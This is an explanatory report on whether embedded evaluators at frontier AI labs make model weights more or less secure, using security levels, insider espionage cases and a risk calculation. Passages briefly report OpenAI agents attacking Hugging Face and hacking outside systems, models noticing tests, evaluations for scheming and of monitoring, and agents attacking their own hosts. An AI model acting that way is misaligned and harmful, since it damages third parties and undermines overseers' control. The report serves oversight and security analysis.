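# Do embedded inspectors make frontier AI labs more or less secure?

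## What are embedded inspectors, and why might they affect a lab's security?

An embedded inspector is a person who answers to a government and works continuously inside a company to oversee it. Large banks and nuclear power plants have had embedded inspectors for decades. Some researchers want the same for frontier AI labs, the few companies that build the most capable AI models, and during 2026 two of those companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, began to let in staff from private organisations for similar work. The aim is to improve safety, since an outsider who watches a model being developed may notice a danger that the company has missed, or has noticed and kept to itself. But each inspector is also one more person with access to the offices and computers of a company whose technology foreign spies and competitors want.

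### What there is to steal

A thief would most want a lab's model weights, the numbers that make up a current AI model. Training adjusts these billions or trillions of numbers until the model does well at its tasks, and nearly everything the company spends on training goes into producing them. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on other computers without the owner's consent and without paying to train it again. Despite its value, the copy is easy to carry. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a drive small enough for a shirt pocket.

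States have several motives for weight theft, which means the unauthorised copying of weights by an insider, an outside attacker or both. Training a frontier model takes an enormous number of advanced chips, whose sale to China and some other countries the United States restricts, but running a finished model takes far fewer. A lab can monitor its own service for misuse and close accounts, but it cannot supervise a stolen copy or recall it. A thief who holds the weights can train away the model's refusals and use it to write malicious code. A rival company would have more trouble using a stolen model openly, because it would face a lawsuit, but its engineers could still study the model or use its answers to train their own.

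Labs also have algorithmic secrets, meaning knowledge of how they train their models. These can leak through documents and conversation, so an evaluator without access to the model weights may still learn a good deal.

An insider is anyone with authorised access to a lab's premises, systems or confidential information, whoever employs them. This includes staff, contractors, some of the cloud provider's engineers and an embedded evaluator on a borrowed laptop. Being an insider doesn't imply wrongdoing. An insider may steal on purpose, give in to blackmail, or lose control of a password that somebody else then uses. Most people at a lab cannot reach the weights. A smaller group has weight-relevant access, meaning access that could, alone or with help, lead to weight theft. A newcomer who joins that group probably adds far more risk than one who gets only a desk and some documents.

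### Inspectors, evaluators, auditors and testers

An embedded evaluator does much the same work as an embedded inspector but comes from a private outside organisation, under an agreement with the company. The two differ mainly in their power. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, describes government supervision as a right to gather information combined with discretion to act on it. Under Wills's proposal, a supervisor could read an AI company's internal documents, sit in on its meetings and question employees at any level, then delay a release, demand changes or, in an extreme case, revoke a licence.

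An evaluator has only the powers that its agreement with the lab grants. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR, the nonprofit that now works inside Anthropic, has no authority there that Anthropic cannot take away. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and too close to the labs, and METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. This criticism is about independence, but it also matters for security because an evaluator who finds a badly protected server can report it but cannot order anyone to fix it.

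Outside scrutiny of AI models used to happen mostly at a distance. Remote testers work on a model over the internet, and visiting auditors come to the lab only for a set examination. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), AI companies had for some time brought in outside researchers to assess what their models could do and to find safety loopholes the companies had missed. These researchers often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before the public did.

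Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this comes too late. It said some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a new model internally, long before release. Much also depends on the procedures and controls around the model, which a remote tester cannot see, and models can sometimes tell that they are being tested. Apollo's main example is the attack by OpenAI's autonomous agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026. The problem arose much earlier in development, so tests of the final version could not have caught it.

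Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators with access comparable to an employee's, who can watch models in training, follow decisions about how the company builds and deploys them, and talk directly to staff. All of this helps them judge safety, but much of it would also interest an intelligence officer. A remote tester sees little beyond the model's answers, while an embedded evaluator may work on a computer connected to the company's own network.

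### Who works inside the labs

The present arrangements date from September 2026, soon after the Hugging Face attack. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge on 12 September.

Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team that access. The team has six members, with company equipment, workspace and internal tools much like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR was already on the premises by then, as its first large assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).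 That work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff. The resulting report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), appeared in November with much of its evidence redacted at Anthropic's request.

For security, the headcount of six matters more than the two and a half full-time posts, which measure how much work gets done. Somebody could approach any of the six people with credentials, even if several of them come in only part of the week.

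Anthropic also works with SecureBio and with the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads its side of the partnership. In September the details of how embedded evaluation would work were still unsettled. The number of embedded evaluators will probably grow, because Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation.

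OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four outside organisations. Apollo Research's team is the largest whose size has been published. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo says that six of its people will work within OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it will spend six weeks on site from early December, reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour.

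The other two are METR and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's account of their work. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for success. It also has a preliminary agreement to test the company's monitoring systems. Goodfire will send researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks a lot like contract work, because OpenAI's own researchers will be the main readers of its findings.

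Whether all this counts as embedding is debatable. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and several researchers told NPR that the programme falls well short of what Altman had promised. But narrower access has a security benefit, because people with less access have less to lose or leak.

The published team sizes total twelve people across the two companies. Adding Transluce, Goodfire and METR's work at OpenAI might double that, though this is a guess. Either total is small compared with the thousands of people the two labs employ. But METR has agreements with both companies, so one small nonprofit will hold confidential knowledge about two direct competitors.

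### The White House accord

Outside scrutiny is also part of a political bargain. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact that President Trump called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) lists the signers as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. They accepted "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by the board.

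The accord had no deadlines until early December, when the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company (Stan lists SpaceX instead of xAI) is to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. By the same date, each must also set up its own safety-monitoring team and publish a timetable for technical controls on its models. Minimum in-house standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to check compliance.

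The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. A company could meet the first deadline by hiring an external auditor that visits twice a year, without embedding one. OpenAI presents its four assessors as part of keeping its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible but notes that Altman's own pledge went further.

None of the evaluators described so far works for a government. No government has announced that it has staff permanently inside a frontier AI lab, although an unannounced posting is hard to rule out. Embedded inspectors in the strict sense are for now a proposal. That may change, as Anthropic has given itself until 15 December to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

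### Bank examiners and resident inspectors

Amodei cited banking as the precedent, and Anthropic has compared its METR team to resident bank examiners. The US Federal Reserve assigns a dedicated team to each of the largest banks. In 2014, it had 15 to 20 people working exclusively on each of the eight biggest. These examiners spend most of their time reading reports, some of which the bank files daily, and they regularly meet its managers to ask how they made decisions. They occasionally examine one subject in depth. Examiners don't have to be based at the bank. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, another US bank regulator, has tended to keep examiners permanently in the banks' offices, whereas British regulators mostly work from their own. Under both arrangements, examiners monitor one firm continuously and have a legal right to see almost anything in it.

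Nuclear power is the more literal model. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, stations resident inspectors at the country's 54 nuclear plants, traditionally at least two to a site. They have offices there, walk the plant, watch maintenance and control-room work, and call on visiting specialists for larger examinations. The commission limits how long an inspector may stay at one plant, so that familiarity does not impair their judgement. Stationing inspectors on site clearly makes sense for nuclear plants, because faults such as a leaking valve are physical and have a specific location.

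A lab might host two or three inspectors if it followed the nuclear precedent, or 15 to 20 if it followed the banking one. Anthropic's six fall in between. Neither precedent is a good guide to the risk of theft. Bank examiners learn valuable secrets but cannot steal the bank itself, and resident nuclear inspectors cannot steal a reactor, whereas an AI lab's most valuable asset is a file, which can be copied.

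### Two claims about security

One argument is that embedded inspectors make a lab less secure because they add to the number of insiders. Each is another person whom a foreign service might bribe, threaten or plant, and another set of credentials to steal. Wills, who favours supervision, concedes that access to companies' information may make supervisors a target for cyberattack. METR, an evaluator, reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to publicly available models, and somebody later systematically probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes that neither incident exposed sensitive information. Both incidents were minor, and both came before the October announcement of METR's wider access at Anthropic, which must have made it a more attractive target.

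The opposing claim is that outside scrutiny improves security, because companies neglect problems that outsiders can't see. Basu recounts that on the day of the accord, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, people inside the company saw the danger but could not get management to act. Executives would find it harder to dismiss an inspector with legal authority, and even evaluators without that authority can publish their findings. Wills adds that supervisors could spread good practices from one developer to another.

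Both claims can be true of the same six people, in which case the answer depends on which effect is larger. One current weakness of the second claim is that the stated subjects of OpenAI's four assessments don't include protecting the weights from human thieves. The assessments cover how its models behave and whether its safeguards would catch them misbehaving, so any improvement in the weights' security would be a by-product.

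## How well are model weights protected now, and against whom?

How much harm or good an inspector could do depends on how secure the weights already are. If ordinary criminals could steal them, a critical outsider would find plenty to fix, and one more insider would add little risk. If only a major intelligence service could steal them, each person with access would add more risk, because recruiting one of them might be the service's easiest route. The leading labs place themselves between these cases, saying they defend against criminals but not claiming to stop a determined state.

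### RAND's five levels

A lab's security is usually measured against the five levels in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the nonprofit research organisation RAND (2024). Each level is defined by the strongest attacker that a lab at that level should keep out. The report drew on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies.

| Level | Strongest attacker it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
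|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy target | One professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies on a standard operation | A hundred specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable state agencies on a top-priority operation | A thousand specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

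No security level guarantees protection. A lab at SL3 would likely stop a criminal syndicate, but even a lab at SL5 could only plausibly claim to stop most of the strongest states' top-priority operations.

Insiders first appear as a threat at SL3, alongside the syndicates, typically as a disgruntled employee acting alone. An insider recruited by a foreign intelligence service is harder to stop and belongs at SL4 or SL5, because the service adds money, patience and technical help. So a lab at SL3 has in principle prepared for a dishonest inspector, but not for one who works for a capable state.

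In 2024, RAND thought that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers, and that the necessary measures might take five years to develop and install. It also listed eight more urgent steps that frontier labs had not fully carried out, most of which a lab could finish within about a year if it made them a priority. One was to reduce the number of people authorised to access the weights. An inspector who needs access would add to that number. Another was to hire outside specialists to attack the lab's defences as a realistic adversary would, and an inspector who examines security could serve much the same purpose.

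RAND considered weights easier to protect than most of a lab's other secrets. Weights are bulky, which makes copying them easier to notice. Most people who work with a model don't need to read its weights in full, so a lab can give them an interface that lets them use the model but makes the weights hard to copy. A model's architecture, the structure whose weights are set by training, is small enough for an engineer to remember, and many more people need to know it.

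Some of what RAND recommended is still unfinished. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what the field should do next. Hardware that keeps weights encrypted while a model runs and tamper-resistant modules for storing them were high on the list, and RAND had called for both two years earlier. They also concluded that states pose threats no company can handle alone, and they want governments to share classified intelligence with labs and help vet lab staff. Several of the authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing and audits to labs, so they have a commercial interest in some of the recommendations, but RAND made the same judgement about states.

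### What the labs promise

Labs describe their security commitments in frameworks that specify which precautions a model requires, given its abilities. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey written with guidance from over 100 experts, twelve companies published or updated such a framework in 2025, and most such efforts remain voluntary.

Anthropic has been unusually explicit about which attackers it does not promise to stop. In May 2025, it began applying a stricter security standard, ASL-3, to its most capable model. The standard was meant to stop criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and most employees. It did not cover states that target Anthropic specifically, and about a week before applying it, Anthropic also excluded "sophisticated" insiders and insiders whom a state has compromised. When Anthropic rewrote its safety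 policy in February 2026, it treated security against the best-resourced attackers as a subject for ambitious research, which suggests it did not think it had achieved that level of security.

An embedded evaluator recruited by a foreign intelligence service would be a state-compromised insider, a threat the 2025 ASL-3 standard did not cover. The standard also did not cover an Anthropic engineer recruited the same way, who may well have far more access than the evaluator.

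Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale directly. Its framework, as revised in September 2025, recommends protection in line with SL2 for models with several kinds of dangerous ability, rising to SL4 for a model that could automate AI research. These recommendations apply to models that reach a given threshold, and outsiders can't tell from them which level Google's systems meet today.

OpenAI's framework of April 2025 lists the kinds of security control that a highly capable model requires, including regular third-party audits, but it doesn't use RAND's levels. This makes it hard to tell which attackers OpenAI expects to stop, though the audits give outsiders a role in checking its security. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, went further in August 2025, saying that its security was sufficient to prevent a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical information about its models. That same month,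 it sued a former engineer whom it accused of taking its code.

Under a European Union code of practice published in July 2025, signatories are expected to specify which attackers their security is meant to withstand, and the list has to include insiders. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and xAI signed its chapter on safety and security. But a lab can do this without planning for an insider backed by a state, which is the hardest case.

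On this evidence, the leading labs were probably at about SL3 at best when they wrote these documents, and perhaps below it in places. They may have improved since. A framework also describes what a lab intends to do, and few outsiders have been able to check whether the lab does it.

### The record of weight theft

Nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of weights from a leading lab by early December 2026. The closest cases are two leaks. RAND counts one known case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time was permanently leaked.

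In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online for anyone to download. A model from Mistral, a French AI company, leaked in January 2024. The company's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access for releasing a compressed copy of an older model.

In both cases the company had sent copies of the weights to outsiders and relied on them to keep those copies private. Embedded evaluators are also trusted outsiders, but an evaluator who works on the lab's own computers, under its monitoring, doesn't need to hold a copy. The leaks are therefore weaker evidence against embedding evaluators than against distributing weights.

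It is hard to tell how reassuring the lack of confirmed thefts is. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice, and a state that had obtained a frontier model would have good reason to keep quiet. Companies don't always disclose breaches either. *The New York Times* reported in July 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details of its technology from staff discussions. The hacker reportedly did not reach the systems where the company builds its models, so this was a theft of algorithmic secrets rather than weights. OpenAI had told its employees about the breach but not the public or the FBI.

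### Employees accused of taking secrets

Court records document insiders better, because a company that suspects an employee knows whom to sue. The most fully documented case is that of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer whom a jury convicted in January 2026. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* describes the evidence. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, Ding copied more than two thousand pages of confidential information to a personal account. The pages described the chips, networking equipment and software that Google uses to train and run large AI models. Meanwhile, Ding was in talks to become chief technology officer of one Chinese company and was founding another.

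Ding was still at Google in December 2023, some nineteen months after the copying began and long after it had ended. According to the original indictment, Google found the uploads only after learning, at the end of that month, that Ding had appeared publicly before investors in Beijing as the head of an AI company.

In August 2026 the judge threw out all seven counts of economic espionage, finding too little evidence that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that the thefts would (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The seven convictions for stealing trade secrets stood. On 1 September Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison and ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). The Justice Department is appealing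 the dismissal, and in October the State Department imposed sanctions on five Chinese companies connected to Ding (ABC News, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026). Ding is also appealing.

The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The disorganisation helped Ding in court, but it also suggests that a more careful thief might have gone unnoticed for even longer at one of the world's most experienced technology companies. Google has presumably tightened its controls since 2023.

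xAI's case against Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers, concerns a much quicker theft. Li had access to every part of the company's technology and allegedly uploaded confidential material to personal storage on 25 July 2025, three days before resigning to join OpenAI, according to PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT beating technology*. xAI sued on 28 August, so it took at most five weeks to notice. It says that Li admitted the theft in writing with a criminal lawyer present, as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) reports.

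In September 2025 Li's lawyer accepted that a judge would issue a temporary restraining order, but worried that complying with parts of it could incriminate Li in a possible criminal case. xAI also sued OpenAI. A judge permanently dismissed that suit in June 2026 because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to disclose anything or that its engineers knew of any disclosure, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The ruling didn't settle whether Li took the material.

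On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device in a conference room that executives used. Nine days later, police arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who had joined the company in July 2025. He denies the single charge of secretly recording private conversations and will stand trial on 20 January 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*). Prosecutors have pointed to frequent contact between Alfozan and a member of the Saudi royal family, but they have not charged him with espionage. OpenAI says it found no proof that he took source code or customer data.

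A judge agreed in November to release Alfozan on a $1 million bond. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) reports that the defence said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft, and that prosecutors replied that their investigation wasn't over. By December, prosecutors wanted Alfozan back in custody because of ties to Saudi Arabia, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*.

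OpenAI also alleges that another former employee sent more than 100 files about an unreleased device to personal accounts before returning to Apple (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI says ex-employee took device files before returning to Apple*). That is closer to an ordinary commercial dispute than to espionage.

None of these four cases is known to have involved model weights. They involved documents, code, product plans and perhaps conversation, which many employees have access to and which are easier to take than weights.

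### Outside attack is getting cheaper

RAND's scale assumes that a serious attack takes skilled people, who are in limited supply. AI is weakening that assumption. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated computer network used to practise attack and defence. Both OpenAI models broke into a hardened company network without human help in every run they completed. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded, and no model had beaten the institute's smaller, weakly defended network until April.

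In this test, the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network while they attacked it, and a setup error gave them more initial access than the institute had intended. A frontier lab has a security team watching for intruders, which would probably notice some of what the models did. The test therefore doesn't show that anyone with $168 can now steal a lab's weights. But the operation that RAND priced at up to $1 million in 2024 consisted largely of expert labour, and the cost of that labour seems to be falling sharply.

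Defenders have these models too, and a lab can usually set its newest one to search its own network for weaknesses months before criminals can use anything comparable. Whether this advantage is enough depends on how quickly the lab fixes the weaknesses it finds.

Cheaper attacks also let insiders do more. An ordinary account on the company's network gives an attacker a head start, somewhat like the extra access in the institute's test, and using it no longer takes an expert, whether the attacker is an employee or an outsider who stole the password. Giving employees or evaluators even low-level access is therefore probably riskier than it used to be.

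### How much of the risk comes from insiders?

Almost all known losses of secrets from AI companies involve insiders, but the public cases are a biased sample. A company can identify a former employee and take them to court, whereas it may never learn who broke in from abroad, and a government that does know may prefer to keep it secret. Insider cases may also be undercounted to some extent, since someone with permission to open a file may leave nothing suspicious behind.

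Insider and outsider thefts also overlap. If a foreign service bribes an engineer to help its hackers, both an insider and an outsider are responsible. If it steals an evaluator's password, the evaluator has done nothing wrong, but the theft still depends on their access. Some estimates of the share of thefts that involve insiders would count both cases, and others would count neither. A theft by an AI agent working inside a lab would also be hard to classify, because it would involve no human insider. Gekker and colleagues want labs to plan for agents that attack the systems they run on.

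There are no confirmed thefts to count, so any figure for the share of theft risk that comes from human insiders is a guess. Anything from a tenth to well over half would fit the public record. The share may be falling as outside attacks get easier, but it would rise again if labs secured their networks faster than they improved their vetting. The share matters because the direct risk an inspector adds is almost all insider risk, so the smaller the share is, the less six inspectors can add to the total.

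## How much does each extra insider add to the risk of theft?

How much risk six inspectors add depends mainly on how many people already have similar access. A short calculation can estimate the effect, although most of its inputs are guesses.

### The calculation

Suppose that N people at a lab have weight-relevant access, and that each has the same small chance, p, of becoming the route of a theft in a given year. This covers lost passwords as well as deliberate theft. Each person has a chance of 1 − p of getting through the year without this happening. If what happens to one has no bearing on the others, the chance that all N get through is (1 − p)^N. The insider risk is what remains:

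**Insider risk = 1 − (1 − p)^N**

When the result is small, it is almost exactly N × p. With 500 people and a p of one in 100,000, the full formula gives 0.4988% a year and N × p gives 0.5%.

An inspector's relative risk, m, is how likely one inspector is to be the route of a theft, compared with one employee who has weight-relevant access. If m is 5, the inspector is five times as likely. Together, k inspectors add about k × m × p, which is km/N of the existing insider risk. The p cancels out, which is convenient because p is very hard to estimate.

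Some thieves will break in without using an insider at all, and inspectors don't add to that part of the risk. If insiders account for a share s of all theft risk, then:

**Rise in total theft risk = s × k × m / N**

The share s has to include thefts in which an outsider uses an insider's account, because p includes them. The table shows the result for six inspectors, first if insiders account for a tenth of the risk and then if they account for half.

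| People with weight-relevant access (N) | Relative risk (m) | Rise if s = 0.1 | Rise if s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 0.12% | 0.6% |
| 500 | 5 | 0.6% | 3% |
| 50 | 1 | 1.2% | 6% |
| 50 | 5 | 6% | 30% |

These are relative increases. If a lab had a 10% chance of having its weights stolen in a year, a rise of 0.6% would take it to 10.06%, a rise of 6% to 10.6%, and a rise of 30% to 13%. Whether any of these increases is worth accepting depends on how much theft risk the inspectors remove.

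The calculation covers one year, so the added risk depends on how long inspectors stay. Apollo's six people are due to spend four months at OpenAI. If OpenAI closes their accounts on time, they add about a third as much risk of weight theft as six people who stay all year. Working part-time doesn't reduce the risk in the same way, because an inspector's password still works during their time off.

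### Who belongs in the denominator

The inspectors should be compared with the staff who can reach the weights, not with the whole workforce. Suppose a company has 3,000 staff, only 50 of whom can reach the weights, and six inspectors join those 50 on equal terms. With s at a half, the formula gives a rise of 6%. That is sixty times the 0.1% rise it gives if the six are compared with all 3,000 staff, of whom they are 0.2%. "A few among hundreds" can mislead in the same way if most of those hundreds cannot reach the weights.

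No leading lab is known to have published its N. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how large it should be. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless labs drastically cut the number of people authorised to access them, for instance to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. If N were 20, six inspectors with the same access would raise the total risk by 15%.

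The opposite mistake is to use the small denominator for inspectors who never get access relevant to the weights. An evaluator who reads documents and interviews staff has an m well below 1, at least for weight theft. Six evaluators with an m of 0.05 would add 0.3% at a lab with an N of 50. The access inspectors have therefore matters at least as much as their number.

The number of authorised people isn't quite the right denominator either, because people without permission sometimes get access. The best evidence on this comes from government secrets. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences, drawn from a database kept by a US Defense Department research centre. Of the 67 who began in 1990 or later, 29 had no security clearance (official permission to see classified information) when they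 started. Some of them passed on only unclassified material. Over the whole period, though, 21 of the 62 offenders without a clearance relied on an accomplice who had access, and five stole classified papers.

One of the five was Randy Jeffries, a messenger at a Washington firm that transcribed testimony for federal agencies and congressional committees. In 1985, two months into the job, he took home classified pages he was supposed to destroy and offered them to the Soviet Union. The firm had lied to government auditors about its security procedures.

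A better calculation would count each employee according to their level of access. Suppose 50 people have full weight-relevant access and count as 1 each, while 3,000 others have a remote chance of getting it and count as 0.01 each. The effective N is then 50 + 30 = 80, and six inspectors with an m of 1 raise the total risk by just under 4% instead of 6%. These values are invented, but a lab's own security team could probably make fair estimates of the real ones.

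Restricting access doesn't make inspectors more dangerous, though the table could be read that way. Suppose insiders account for half the risk at a lab where N is 500. If the lab cuts N to 50 and nothing else changes, its insider risk falls by 90%, and insiders then account for only about 9% of a smaller total. The six inspectors add the same absolute risk as before, which raises this smaller total by about 1.1%. The 6% in the table is for a different lab, where just 50 people account for half the risk.

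### How often do trusted people turn?

The absolute risk that inspectors add depends on p, even though p cancels out of the relative increase. There are no confirmed thefts of frontier weights to count, so the longest comparable record is that of Americans with security clearances who became spies.

Herbig found that 37 of the 67 recent offenders held a clearance when they began. Calculating a rate requires the number of people who held clearances over those 26 years. The Federation of American Scientists (2011), a nonprofit that tracks government secrecy, gives about 3.2 million for 1993 and 4.27 million for October 2010. The Federation's *Security-Cleared Population Rises to 5.1 Million* (2014) records a later increase, but the total had fallen to 4.24 million by October 2019, according to the *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020) from ODNI, the office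 that oversees American intelligence agencies.

With an average of 4 million cleared people, 37 spies in 26 years is about one new known spy a year for every 2.8 million. The rate was higher in the 1980s, when 50 people with clearances began spying and the cleared population was about 4.2 million, or one a year for every 840,000. Limiting the recent count to Top Secret clearances leaves 26 spies among perhaps 1.4 million people, or one a year for every 1.4 million.

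The counts of cleared people used to calculate the rate are unreliable. Until the first exact count in 2010, GAO, the government's own auditor, had been missing more than a million clearances. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) checked 305 statistics from seven agencies, including counts of cleared people, and found 63% of them inaccurate or incomplete. The counts also include many people who never use their clearance, a problem much like the one at AI labs. Only 2.95 million of the 4.24 million people in ODNI's count had access to classified information, and counting just those people would raise the rate by about 40%. None of this changes the order of magnitude, which is somewhere near one in a million a year.

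If p were one in 2.8 million, a group of 500 people would produce a known spy about once every 5,600 years, and six inspectors would add a chance of about one in 470,000 each year, which is too small to worry about. But there are good reasons to think p is much higher at an AI lab.

The record of espionage includes only spies who were caught and whose cases became public. Herbig has no doubt there are others. Marta Velazquez, a government lawyer, began working for Cuban intelligence in 1983, but the public learned of it only in 2013. Kendall Myers, a State Department analyst, and his wife Gwendolyn spied for Cuba for 30 years. Herbig's database grew from 173 people to 209 between the 2008 and 2017 editions, and some of the people added had begun spying decades earlier.

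The most recent period is bound to be the least complete, because a spy who started in 2012 and was still undiscovered in 2015 is missing from it. Herbig calls the decline in long spying careers heartening. Of those who began before 1980, 37% spied for at least five years, compared with 18% of those who began since 1990. Some of this decline may be real, but some must come from ending the count in 2015. If investigators had found only one spy in ten, p would be about one in 280,000.

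A bigger reason is that most people with security clearances are of little interest to a foreign intelligence service. Hundreds of thousands of them are soldiers and contractors who know nothing that another country would spend years trying to learn. But the few hundred people who can access a frontier model's weights may all be worth approaching, and a service that wanted the weights would concentrate on them.

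The few known cases at AI companies support the same conclusion. Since 2022, three employees of Google, xAI and OpenAI have been publicly accused of taking confidential material or recording private conversations about it. If those companies together averaged 20,000 AI staff over the five years, which is a guess, that is one accusation a year for every 33,000 people, more than 80 times the rate for clearance holders. This rate counts accusations about secrets of some kind, not weight thefts.

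In other ways, the espionage record may overstate the risk. Nineteen of the 67 recent offenders were intercepted before they had passed anything on, several of them in FBI stings, and they might never have found a real buyer. Robert Hoffman, a retired Navy technician, wrote out secrets from memory for FBI agents posing as Russians. Nobody could memorize a trillion weights, so the rate for clearance holders is probably a better guide to the theft of algorithmic secrets than to the theft of weights.

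We can estimate p by working backwards from people's estimates of the total risk. If a lab has a 5% chance of losing its weights each year, and insiders account for half of that, the insider risk is 2.5% a year. Spread over 500 people, that makes p one in 20,000, about 140 times the rate for known spies with clearances. Spread over 50 people, it makes p one in 2,000. These numbers aren't absurd for people whom several intelligence services may be targeting, but the espionage record alone doesn't support them. Anyone who finds them too high would have to lower either their estimate of the total risk or the insiders' share of it.

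### What makes an inspector riskier than an employee, or safer?

The relative risk m is roughly the product of four factors: how much the inspector can access, how attractive they are as a target, how susceptible they are to an approach or a temptation, and how likely the lab is to fail to catch them in time. The factors aren't fully independent, since a spy service has little reason to pursue somebody who can't access anything.

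**Access** varies most. An evaluator confined to documents might have a hundredth of an engineer's ability to get at the weights, while one who runs experiments on an unreleased model might have nearly all of it. Estimates based on the access an inspector's contract allows may be too low. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), which applies lessons from staff security to AI, notes that insiders typically acquire more access than their role gives them. Inspectors are well placed to do this because their job includes asking to see more.

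**Attractiveness** matters only when a spy service chooses the insider, which it usually doesn't. Of the 66 recent offenders whose route into spying Herbig could determine, 39 volunteered, friends or family drew in 11, and a foreign intelligence service recruited 16. So if a service found inspectors three times as attractive as employees, and the two groups were otherwise alike, m would rise to only about 1.5. Recruitment may be much more common in spying on AI labs. Martin and Mercer think that insiders whom a capable state recruits and directs can do the most harm. Recruiting one evaluator who works at two rival labs would also give a service access to both.

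**Susceptibility** covers debts, grievances, divided loyalties and carelessness. Money was a motive for 28% of the recent offenders in Herbig's study and divided loyalties for 22%, while 68% received no payment. Vetting is meant to find these weaknesses, but vetting people only before they join has limits, because most known insiders turn afterwards.

Government contractors offer a crude comparison with embedded inspectors, since both work inside an organisation that doesn't employ them. Of the 45 recent offenders who were in the military, in the civil service or on a government contract, 14 (31%) were contractors. Contractors made up at least 24% of people with security clearances in 2019. With so few cases, the gap is too small to show that outsiders are more likely to offend.

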